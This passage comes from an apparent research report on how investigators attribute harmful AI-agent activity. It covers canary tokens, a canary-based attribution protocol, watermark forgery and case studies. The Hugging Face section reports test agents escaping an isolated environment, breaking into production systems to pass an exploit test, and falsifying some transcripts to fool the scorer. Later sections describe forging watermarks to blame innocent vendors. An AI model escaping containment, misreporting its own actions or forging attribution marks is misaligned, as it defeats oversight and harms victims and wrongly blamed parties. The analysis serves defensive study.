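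That calculation assumes that matches are independent accidents, so it does not cover deliberate ones. An attacker who can make one harmless image match the list may be able to make 30 match. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that this was a realistic concern by producing collisions, which are different images with the same hash. It also changed images so that NeuralHash no longer recognised them, and concluded that NeuralHash should not be installed in its current state.

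Such attacks typically relied on access to the neural network's inner workings. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) found a more basic weakness in that the hash responds roughly linearly to changes in an image, which makes it more predictable. The paper argued that strong attacks that work without access to the network's inner workings may point to deeper structural flaws.

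People feared that someone could frame a user by getting harmless-looking images with matching hashes into their photo library. Apple had two further safeguards against this. Its servers would check the low-resolution versions with a second, independent perceptual hash, chosen to reject images altered to fool NeuralHash. Any images that passed would go to a human reviewer, who would see that they did not show child abuse and leave the account alone.

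The blog Educated Guesswork notes that Apple had not mentioned the second hash when it first announced the system. The blog lists the secrecy of the hash database as another defence, since an attacker would not know which hashes to imitate. But anyone who already had one of the listed images could compute its hash.

The published attacks defeated NeuralHash, but a forged match would still have had to get past the second hash and the reviewer before Apple disabled an account. Apple's design was therefore much better protected against framing than one might conclude from the researchers' results. However, the reviewers would only have checked whether the images showed child abuse. If someone had put real abuse images in an innocent person's library, Apple would have reported that person even with every safeguard working as intended.

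### A marker with no history

In all these systems, a penalty could follow from the presence of a marker without a reliable check on how it got there.

| Case | What the system could detect | What could go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| PunkBuster in 2008, and Ricochet | Suspicious text in a computer's memory | Who had sent the text |
| GGC-Stream | A report of cheating from a member server | Whether PunkBuster had actually found any |
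| Microsoft's antivirus program | A file's resemblance to known malware | Whether that "malware" was a doctored copy of the same file |
| AdSense | Clicks that were not genuine | Who was behind them, if Google did not recognise sabotage |
| NeuralHash | Photos that matched the list, which reviewers would then examine | Who had put the photos in the library |

Most of the confirmed attacks were discovered because they were large or because the attackers talked about them. Microsoft heard from many customers at once, and the Battlefield attacker wanted credit. An attacker who framed a single account and told no one would leave neither of these signs.

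The furniture shop could be in this position if its vendor automatically suspended every account in which a particular canary appeared. Anyone able to send the canary to the shop's agent could then get the shop suspended, even if the vendor's search worked perfectly. Requiring more matches would make accidental suspensions less likely, but it would do little against someone who could send the canary repeatedly.

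## How reliably have AI agents been identified in public incidents?

Investigators have identified AI agents with very different degrees of certainty. In the best-documented case, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, they traced the attack to a company and two of its models because that company had the records and came forward. In other cases from 2025 and 2026, the evidence was a disputed interpretation of web traffic, a malware file with no known author, or an account's self-description.

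### The intrusion into Hugging Face

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it was sure that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model the agents ran on. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, which its own AI agents had used to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It still could not tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without a vendor.

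The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test, called ExploitGym, ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. From 8 July, agents got around the controls. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

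On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and this alert began the investigation that solved the case. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw no connection with Hugging Face. The agents that set off the alert had been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The technical report treats that attack as separate from the one on Hugging Face.

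The two incidents were linked on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files in an account on another company's storage platform, which the agents had used as a staging area. The responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two were the same incident.

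Each of these matches would have been weak evidence by itself. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents found were publicly exposed, so other attackers could have found them too. The storage account belonged to a user whose credentials had also leaked. A hostname is only text, and Hugging Face could hardly have accused OpenAI based on that alone. The matches became convincing because OpenAI could compare all three with private records of its agents' actions.

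OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say how much the team had learned from Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI added that the pre-release model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. According to the technical report, the prototype carried out most of the activity.

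*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that outside researchers later spent at OpenAI's offices, examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and the researchers did not check how it had made the link to Hugging Face, because OpenAI's investigation was outside their scope. Still, they saw detailed records of the agents carrying out the attack, and OpenAI had little to gain from a false confession.

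Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, so the record did not always show what the agent had done. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and was meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, not to get someone else blamed. An investigator who relied on an agent's record of its own actions could still be misled.

Some innocent parties could easily have come under suspicion. The agents launched the attack from a web application that someone else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI also reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services, including one they used to relay traffic. Anyone tracing that traffic back from Hugging Face would have reached these account holders before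 reaching OpenAI. Nothing suggests the agents chose them as scapegoats.

The link to OpenAI was made nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, much faster than the official attribution of Olympic Destroyer. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so it had no customer to identify, and it was willing to admit what had happened. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report Hugging Face published in late July, so the companies' later accounts are less independent than they look.

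### Did Cloudflare count the wrong company's traffic?

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler, the software that collects web pages. Several Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they blocked both names that its crawlers declare. They had also listed Perplexity in robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

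In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare reports that it bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all automated visitors in robots.txt. It then asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity answered with details of their content. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, it saw requests from a visitor that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac. This visitor switched between networks and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped, and no disguised visitor followed.

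Cloudflare also said it had recognised the disguised crawler on tens of thousands of other domains, making 3 million to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 million to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. Cloudflare recognised the disguised crawler using a fingerprint that combined machine learning with network signals, but the post gives no further details.

TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that the 3 million to 6 million daily requests Cloudflare attributed to it were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Cloudflare's total was more than 66 times too high.

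Perplexity's reply that Cloudflare mistook other BrowserBase customers' traffic for its own casts more doubt on Cloudflare's total for disguised requests than on its test. Hardly anyone else had reason to visit the new sites Cloudflare used in the test, so a disguised visit soon after a question to Perplexity was probably on Perplexity's behalf. BrowserBase might have made that visit, since Perplexity admits to using it. The total is much less certain because it depends on whether Cloudflare's fingerprint could distinguish Perplexity's sessions from those of BrowserBase's other customers. BrowserBase's records could settle that. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs access to websites.

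By the time Cloudflare published its findings, it had removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised crawler. If Perplexity is right about the fingerprint, those rules may have blocked other BrowserBase customers.

A crawler that uses a competitor's name directs blame at the competitor, while one that poses as Chrome evades identification. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* reports suspected forgeries that come to about 2.5 per cent of visits under the name Baiduspider and 0.4 per cent under Googlebot. Both names belong to search engines, so the counts are weak evidence of how often people forge the names of AI companies' crawlers, and that rate could differ widely from one crawler to another. ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests, which makes its name harder to forge.

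### A university prototype that looked like malware

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used a language model to write the scripts that searched a computer and then copied or encrypted its files.

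The program came from New York University. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers there had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal while testing it, and ESET found it without knowing where it came from. The researchers called it "Ransomware 3.0" and had built it to show that a language model could run an entire attack.

ESET was more careful than the headlines, calling PromptLock a proof of concept in its original announcement. A longer article by ESET (2025) says that nobody had seen it in a real attack. ESET updated the article on 3 September to report that the researchers had contacted the company and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* is more definite about the match, and says ESET learned the truth within two days.

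ESET could identify the model from the program itself, which called gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. This didn't help find the author, because the model ran locally and there was no vendor log to search. The mistake came to light only because the researchers recognised their own work and, having no reason to hide, wrote to ESET. A criminal developer wouldn't have done so, and might have been glad to see a university blamed.

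ESET was wrong about who had made PromptLock and why, though nobody had planted anything to mislead it. Like the first analysts of Olympic Destroyer, ESET was working from samples on VirusTotal, where a file can arrive with no reliable information about its origin.

### An attacker that named its own model

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking software projects on GitHub, a platform where developers share code. It submitted code changes designed to make the projects' automated checks run its commands. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists at least seven targets, including projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations.

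The profile is the only evidence in Sharma's account for which model was involved. Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper write in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the attacker "claimed to be" an agent running on Opus 4.5, and Pillar Security lists the model as "claimed". The claim may well be true, but anyone can write a profile, and an attacker who used another model could have named Claude as a joke, to attract attention or to embarrass Anthropic. Matching the account's activity to calls in Anthropic's logs could help confirm the claim.

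Researchers know little more about the person behind the account. BoostSecurity links the account to a throwaway one, MegaGame10418, that had tried the same technique against a test project a month earlier. It says the evidence is mixed, because some of that activity may have come from someone reusing public security-training material. Even if the link is right, it doesn't identify the person, because MegaGame10418 is also a pseudonym.

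Hackerbot-claw also may not have done everything that people blamed on it. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, whose releases an attacker deleted. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the project on 28 February, and the attacker then used the token to take over the repository. One piece of evidence is a commit, or saved code change, that appeared 19 minutes after hackerbot-claw's code ran and carried hackerbot-claw's name and a boastful message.

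The project's audit logs suggest that the token was stolen before hackerbot-claw submitted its code. Robert relays a timeline from Trivy's lead maintainer in which someone was already using the stolen token at 12.01 UTC on 27 February, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's submission at 03.17 the next day. Another account had submitted and immediately closed a change early on 27 February, which also triggered the project's automated checks. GitHub has since deleted that account.

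The same person may have controlled both accounts, in which case Sharma identified the right culprit but got the order of events wrong. Or a second attacker may have taken the token first, and the damage may have been wrongly attributed to hackerbot-claw. The published timeline fits either explanation. It gives no reason to think that anyone tried to frame hackerbot-claw, which advertised itself.

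### Moltbook, where anyone could post as any agent

In early 2026, posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral partly because some readers thought the agents were talking to each other spontaneously. 404 Media then reported that a misconfigured database let outsiders take control of any agent and post whatever they liked.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that Wiz could read and change all the data on the platform, including 1.5 million authentication tokens, the secret strings that the site used to recognise each agent. About 17,000 people were behind the agents, or roughly one person for every 88 tokens. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could also edit existing posts, and that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written something.

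An investigator looking into an abusive Moltbook post from this period would have had very little reliable evidence. The agent's name and token would not have shown who wrote the post, and someone could have altered the text afterwards. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, the exposed data also included the records linking agents to their owners. Outsiders could change the whole database, so they could have altered those records too. If the furniture shop had run an agent on Moltbook, anyone who found the database could have made it say something abusive.

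404 Media demonstrated the weakness with permission from the researcher who had found it. This showed that impersonation was possible, but not how often it happened. Nobody can rule out that some of the site's notorious posts came from people impersonating other people's agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that the site's weak verification and poor key handling made large-scale impersonation possible and left identities ambiguous.

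### Framing, error or unknown?

Of these five cases, one was a plain error, one was a correct identification, and the other three remain partly or wholly unresolved. None is a confirmed framing attack on an AI vendor or account holder.

| Case | Main evidence for the identification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Matching records at two companies, and OpenAI's admission | Correct identification |
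| Perplexity | Test websites, and a fingerprint whose details Cloudflare did not give | Disputed; Cloudflare may have counted other companies' traffic |
| PromptLock | A file on VirusTotal | Error, which the real authors corrected |
| hackerbot-claw | The account's own profile | Model and operator unknown; its part in the Trivy damage is uncertain |
| Moltbook | Tokens and records that outsiders could read and change | Impersonation was possible; any malicious use is unknown |

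In the two cases with a clear answer, Hugging Face and PromptLock, the party responsible came forward and had no wish to deny it. Someone who had framed another company would stay silent or deny involvement, so the methods that worked in these cases might not expose a framing attack.

### How many incidents have independent confirmation?

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a wider public dataset of cyberattacks in which attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 incidents, 177 of them from that year. Most involved a person using AI as an assistant, for example to write phishing emails or imitate a voice. In 92 incidents, the AI ran at least part of the attack itself.

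Reports name a model in 119 of the 289 incidents (41 per cent). This figure doesn't show how many of those names a vendor has verified, and some may come from the attacker, as hackerbot-claw's profile illustrates. Of the 289 incidents, 57 (20 per cent) were reported by two or more independent publishers, 201 were reported by only one, and 31 were known only through an incident database.

A report from a single publisher may be reliable, since a vendor that bans an account for hacking and describes what it saw in its logs probably has better evidence than anyone else. But outsiders can't examine those logs, and the customer may never give a public account of what happened. If the vendor identified the wrong customer, a second publisher that relies on the vendor's statement won't discover the mistake.

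The dataset grades 146 incidents as "confirmed", although few incidents have been independently confirmed. The grade applies when the vendor, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. It does not require anyone to establish whose account the attackers used or who was giving the instructions, so an incident could receive the highest grade even if investigators had blamed the wrong customer.

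## What does a canary match prove about an account?

A canary match shows that planted content reached an account, but not how it got there or what the account's owner did. Researchers have proposed canaries as a way to connect harmful behaviour to a vendor's records, a connection that was missing in most of the incidents above. Security teams have long used the same idea in canary tokens, which are decoy files, links or credentials that send an alert when someone uses them. Experience with these tokens shows that an alert can have an innocent cause.

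### Decoy documents

In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues described a system that automatically generated decoys, such as fake tax forms and receipts, for people to keep among their real files. Some contained a beacon, a hidden element that contacts a server when someone opens the document. In a Word file, the beacon was an image that Word had to fetch from the internet. The request sent the server a code for that decoy and the computer's IP address. Other decoys contained passwords for monitored email accounts, and a login from an unfamiliar address raised an alert.

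Whether a beacon sent a signal depended on the software used to open the document. In tests, 21 of 26 documents sent a signal. The ones opened in Google Docs, OpenOffice and Apple's Preview did not, so the absence of an alert was weak evidence that nobody had opened a document.

Bowen and colleagues wanted to catch two kinds of insider: "traitors", who misuse their own accounts, and "masqueraders", who use someone else's. Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) concentrated on masqueraders in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*. They treated an alert from a person's computer as a sign that somebody else was using it, which made the owner the presumed victim. An alert alone doesn't show whether the owner or someone else triggered it, but a vendor that finds a canary in a customer's session may be inclined to presume that the customer is responsible.

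Ben Salem and Stolfo also measured how often owners set off their own decoys. They asked 52 computer science students, in four groups of 13, to place 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys each on their computers. Over about a week, the students accidentally opened decoys 41 times. The group with 10 decoys each had two of these accidents and the group with 40 had 24, so accidents increased faster than the number of decoys. Some probably happened when a media player scanned the music folder for new files, even though the student knew which files were fake.

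In a separate experiment, participants used a computer containing 30 decoys. Those who played a malicious attacker touched nine on average, while those with a harmless or neutral task touched almost none. The number of alerts therefore indicated intent well, but no participant was trying to create a false impression.

Voris, Boggs and Stolfo suggested writing decoys in a language the business doesn't use, so staff would recognise them as fake. That would help staff avoid opening decoys by mistake, but it probably wouldn't stop a program that opens every file in a folder.

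### What a canary token records

Thinkst, a security company that offers free canary tokens, includes a sample alert for an opened decoy web link in its *Syslog Example Logs*. The alert gives the time, the visitor's IP address, an estimated city and country, and details of the browser and operating system. It also has fields for whether the visitor used a VPN, a proxy or the Tor anonymity network.

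Another type of token, described in Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken*, is a unique internet name. Any lookup of the name triggers an alert, whether or not anyone opened the document that contained it. The IP address in the alert belongs to the server that performed the lookup, which may be a public service that many people use. Thinkst warns that this server is not the machine that triggered the token.

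Some details in an alert come from the visitor. The documentation for Cloud Active Defense, a decoy system from the software company SAP, warns that the browser name may be forged. The session and username may be forged too, if the system takes the session value from the visitor's request. An alert could therefore carry an employee's username even if the employee never touched the decoy.

Security products also cause misleading alerts. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* gives the example of GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for passwords and keys left in code. The scanner tries to use anything that looks like a key, which sets off the alert if the key is a decoy. Thinkst adds a note to alerts that look as if they came from the scanner. Thinkst's *Incidents*, an index of its help pages, lists similar notes for Microsoft Defender, Avast and several other products. It also lists a note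 for alerts on decoy Amazon cloud keys when no source IP address is given.

These notes help only when Thinkst can recognise the source. In a guide to setting up tokens, Zeltser calls decoy links the noisiest kind because people click them and automated systems fetch any link they find.

People can also copy a token without knowing it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* suggests placing tokens in code repositories, databases and shared drives, which people routinely copy or back up. A token in a copied file may still show where the file came from. But the IP address in the alert belongs to whoever used the token last, and that person may have had nothing to do with the original copying.

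Very little has been published on deliberate spoofing. Token makers explain which details a visitor can forge and which harmless programs cause alerts, but they don't describe a confirmed case of someone triggering a token to get another person blamed. There also seem to be no measurements of how often this happens. As with false flags, the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

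### Tokens for AI agents

In June 2026, Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* introduced a token designed to catch AI agents. The token is a decoy settings file for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and use outside tools. The file directs an agent to a fake server that appears to offer credentials for other services. The owner can choose to be alerted when an agent connects to the server, or only when it tries to use one of the server's tools.

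The alert gives the agent's IP address, the type of request and the name of any tool it tried to use. Thinkst calls this a "high confidence signal" that someone or something has accessed the place where the owner put the file. The alert doesn't identify the vendor account behind the agent or establish that the agent was hostile. Thinkst also found that a coding assistant could contact the fake server even when the organisation had disabled MCP, by reading the settings file and writing its own commands. An employee's assistant could therefore trigger an alert during ordinary work.

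Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (September 2026) describes a decoy service that questions visiting agents. According to a Thinkst help page, the questions cover the agent's task, identity and environment, and can include the username it runs under and the fingerprint of its SSH key, which identifies a computer to others. Thinkst reports that agents fell for the decoy in every internal test, but in one published example the agent supplied an SSH key that did not exist. An agent that can invent a key can also invent a company name, so its answers are no better evidence of who runs it than hackerbot-claw's profile was.

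Tracebit, another company that makes decoys, tested AI attackers in a cloud environment that contained canaries. Its *Context bomb canaries and AI posture* reports that, across 951 attack runs, 95.9 per cent of the agents that gained administrator access had touched a canary before their first critical action. Every agent in the test was an attacker, so the test did not measure how often an innocent agent would touch one.

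Innocent agents evidently trigger canaries too. Tracebit says that developers' coding agents read everything they can reach, including canaries, and that security teams keep asking whether an alert came from a developer's agent or an attacker's. It now labels alerts by whether the customer has approved the AI product involved. Yet Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere* (2026) advises treating any contact with a decoy as "unauthorized by definition". That may be a sensible rule for deciding which alerts to investigate, but contact alone doesn't show that the agent was unauthorized.

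The labels don't settle the question either, because an attacker may use an approved product. Claude Code is one of the first two products Tracebit's customers can approve, and the same article mentions an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did most of the tactical work.

Both companies also offer decoys containing text meant to trigger a model's safety rules and make an attacking agent stop. Thinkst warns customers to test this feature carefully, because the text could get their own AI vendor accounts suspended even though they had done nothing abusive. Thinkst doesn't report any such suspensions. The risk resembles the PunkBuster bans, in which players lost access because of text that someone else had sent them.

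### How the attribution protocol works

A canary token sends its own alert, whereas the protocol proposed by Chocron and colleagues relies on the vendor to search its logs. It has four steps. In the harassment example from the beginning, they might go as follows:

1. The authority draws up a list of signals that would look natural in a conversation with the support agent. It selects some at random, keeps the selection secret and includes them in a reply to the agent.
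2. It notes when the agent received the reply. It then sends the selected signals to each participating vendor, along with a short time window that allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. Each vendor looks at every session that was active during the window and counts how many of the signals appear in the text the model received.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough of them. It can investigate the accounts itself or report them to the authority.

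Other customers don't have to register their agents, and the authority doesn't get to read unrelated sessions.

The first step is easiest when the authority can contact the agent directly, for example through a chat window or a phone line. If it can't, it has to predict where the agent will go and put the signals there in advance. It then needs a way to know when the agent has read them, such as a file that sends an alert when opened.

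A signal can be an exact string of characters, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. Their example is a reference code in a support message, RMA-7T4Q19, which the vendor can search for like any other text. In tests without deliberate filtering, the vendor found every reference code the researchers had put in a conversation. A long random code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by chance.

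Ordinary processing can destroy an exact code. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, or an agent may lose it when summarising a long conversation for the model. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also remove it. For these situations, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which depend on meaning, style or structure. The signals might include a phone caller's mood and way of speaking, or a web page's layout or the kind of organisation it seems to belong to. The vendor uses a trained classifier to recognise them, even if the wording has changed.

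A single semantic canary, such as anger, is weak evidence by itself because many callers are angry. The authority therefore plants a secret set K of k signals, and a session matches if P, the set of signals the vendor detects in it, includes at least m of them (|P ∩ K| ≥ m). The list used for conversations contained 30 signals, so there were 142,506 possible sets of five.

The threshold affects how often an unmarked conversation matches by chance. If each of five signals appeared independently in a fifth of unmarked conversations, about 5.8 per cent of those conversations would contain at least three signals, 0.7 per cent at least four, and 0.03 per cent all five. Real signals aren't independent, since an angry caller is also more likely to be in a hurry, so the error rates have to come from tests.

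### How often the right and wrong sessions matched

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol with three kinds of agent:

- For conversations, a language model generated 200,000 synthetic exchanges of 12 messages each. The researchers used about 180,000 unmarked ones to measure false matches. To mark a conversation, they had a language model rewrite some of the user's messages so that each displayed one of the chosen signals.
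- For web browsing, they inserted signals into pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
- For cyberattacks, they had an agent try to break into 15 purpose-built practice websites. They used 150 unmarked sessions to set the classifier's thresholds and another 150 to measure false matches.

The table shows the main results and some stricter settings. The true-positive rate is the share of marked sessions or pages that matched, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked ones that did.

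| Setting | Signals planted (k) | Signals required (m) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversation, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web, stricter | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web, strictest | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Cyber | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Cyber, stricter | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

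With five signals, the vendor found 96 to 97 per cent of the marked examples in every setting, but the false-positive rates differed widely. More than one in ten unmarked web pages matched. Requiring all five signals reduced that to one in 50, but also meant missing about one in seven marked pages.

For conversations, lowering the threshold from three of the five signals to two raised the false-positive rate from 1.5 to 14.2 per cent. All of these rates are per session or page, so the number of innocent accounts that match also depends on how many sessions the vendor searches.

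The cyber results are the least certain. The true-positive rate of 96.4 per cent represents 27 of 28 marked sessions, so one more miss would have lowered it to 92.9 per cent. The researchers also disclose that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after comparing settings on the same 150 sessions they used to measure false matches, so the reported rates could be somewhat optimistic.

The cyber tests also show how far real signals are from independent. The classifier detected an average of 6.3 of its 28 signals in an unmarked session. If the signals were independent and equally common, about 1 per cent of sessions would contain at least four of a given five signals. The measured rate was 3.6 per cent, probably because some signals tend to appear together or are much more common than others.

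Another problem is that the marked examples in both the web and cyber tests were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues didn't run a comparison with examples of equal length. They acknowledge that the extra text may have helped the classifier find the signals. The false-positive rates could also be too low, since a longer innocent session has more room for accidental matches.

The researchers also searched marked conversations for the wrong set of signals. With nine signals and a threshold of five, 1.9 per cent of these conversations still matched. So if two authorities are investigating different agents at the same time, a conversation marked by one could occasionally match the other's request.

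None of these tests measures how the protocol would perform in a framing attack. The unmarked examples represent people who never received the planted content, so the false-positive rates cover only coincidence and classifier error. If the content reached an innocent customer's session, the protocol would be working as designed when it reported a match, and the true-positive rate would better estimate how often that would happen.

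### Do the protocol's assumptions rule out framing?

The adversary in the study is an operator who tries to avoid matches by rewriting or discarding what the agent reads. This works for some matches, but it often makes the agent's work worse. Chocron and colleagues do not model or test an adversary who wants someone else's session to match, though some of their assumptions would still make framing harder.

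The authority doesn't reveal which signals it chose, so an operator who knows the full list still doesn't know which ones to remove. This might also hinder someone trying to imitate the signals without seeing the content, but the researchers did not measure that effect. Secrecy offers less protection once the authority has delivered the content, because the recipient then has the signals, whether or not they recognise them. The researchers don't assume that planted content is impossible to recognise.

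The vendor accepts requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason. It also limits how many they can make, keeps a record for auditors and doesn't tell the operator about a request. These rules should prevent a stranger from asking the vendor to search for text they know is in a rival's sessions. They don't help if a genuine authority has been misled about the case, since its request would pass every check.

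The protocol assumes that the vendor searches properly and keeps accurate records of which account each session belongs to. A dishonest or hacked vendor is outside the study's scope. The researchers also assume that an adversary can't force an honest vendor to "return a false match". But if the planted content did reach the furniture shop's session, the vendor would return a true match, so its honesty would not protect the shop.

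Accurate timing lets the vendor search a narrow window, which excludes customers whose agents were inactive then and leaves fewer sessions that could match by coincidence. An authority in a live conversation with the agent knows when it sent the message. If it relies instead on a file or page that sends an alert when opened, the timing can be wrong, as with any canary token. For example, a security scanner might open the file before the agent does, and the authority would then ask the vendor to search the wrong few minutes.

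Chocron and colleagues argue that planting signals in the wrong place causes missed matches, not false ones, because the harmful agent never reads them. This is true only if no other agent reads them. On a public web page, a shopping assistant or a search company's crawler might read the signals and send them to a model. The vendor would then find them in an innocent customer's session within the right window and match the wrong account, without anyone having planned it.

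A canary match is stronger evidence when the authority placed the signals in a private exchange with the harmful agent than when it put them on a public page. Even a private message may pass through more than one account. For example, a marketing firm's agent that is harassing a customer might use another company's translation service, which could run on the same vendor's model. Both companies' accounts would then contain the signals, although only the marketing firm's agent was harassing the customer.

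### From a session to a person

A semantic match may be a coincidence, so the vendor has to rule that out first. A match on a long random code is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the vendor can be nearly certain that the code reached the session. Neither kind of match establishes that the session belonged to the agent that did the harm.

The match alone can't answer that question, because the protocol searches what the model received, and the harm lies in what the agent did afterwards. But the vendor's log also contains the model's output, which a reviewer could compare with the abusive messages the customer received, as part of the review that Chocron and colleagues want before anyone takes action. If the furniture shop's session contained the reference code but no output resembling those messages, there would be little reason to suspect the shop.

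If the output did match, the vendor would have good evidence that the session produced the abuse. But the account's owner might still be innocent, for example if someone stole the credentials or the agent followed instructions an outsider had hidden in a web page.

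## Can watermarks and fingerprints be forged to blame someone else?

Researchers have forged watermarks in laboratory tests, in some cases almost every time they tried. A watermark should be harder to misuse than a canary, because making one is supposed to require a secret key, while anyone can place a canary where an innocent agent will read it. But a forger can sometimes learn enough from marked examples to do without the key, or can copy a marked record. Fingerprints have no key, so a forger would have to make one model pass for another.

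### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a watermark that uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. The division changes from step to step, so readers don't notice a pattern.

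Someone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a text is 200 tokens long. An unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above that, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. If the detector requires four standard deviations, a text needs at least 129 green tokens to match.

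The detector tests only whether green tokens appear more often than chance would predict, and can't identify who chose them. If a forger learns which tokens tend to be green and favours them, the detector will flag the forged text as watermarked too.

Forging a watermark harms a vendor more than removing it. If someone removes the watermark from a text, the vendor can no longer show that its model wrote it, and investigators are no worse off than if the watermark had never existed. If someone forges it, the vendor appears to have produced a text it has never seen, with odds of millions to one against a chance match. *DITTO* (An, Park et al., 2025) warns that such false attributions create a misleading sense of certainty, which is especially dangerous when the text is fake news or propaganda. Because forgery is possible, a guilty vendor can also claim that a genuine watermark is fake.

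### Forged marks in new text

The first successful forgeries were published in 2024. Gu and colleagues trained a model to reproduce another model's text watermark, and Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an attacker who could only query a watermarked model could learn the watermark's rules well enough to forge marked text. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, put the cost of the query-based attack at under $50 and its average success rate at above 80 per cent.

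Later teams got much lower figures from Jovanović's method. When An and colleagues tried it on two models, between 10 and 42 per cent of the forged texts passed. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attacks on watermarks, found that at most 1 per cent did. The original results may still be correct, because the three teams used different models, settings and thresholds. But the differences show that a success rate measured in one set-up doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

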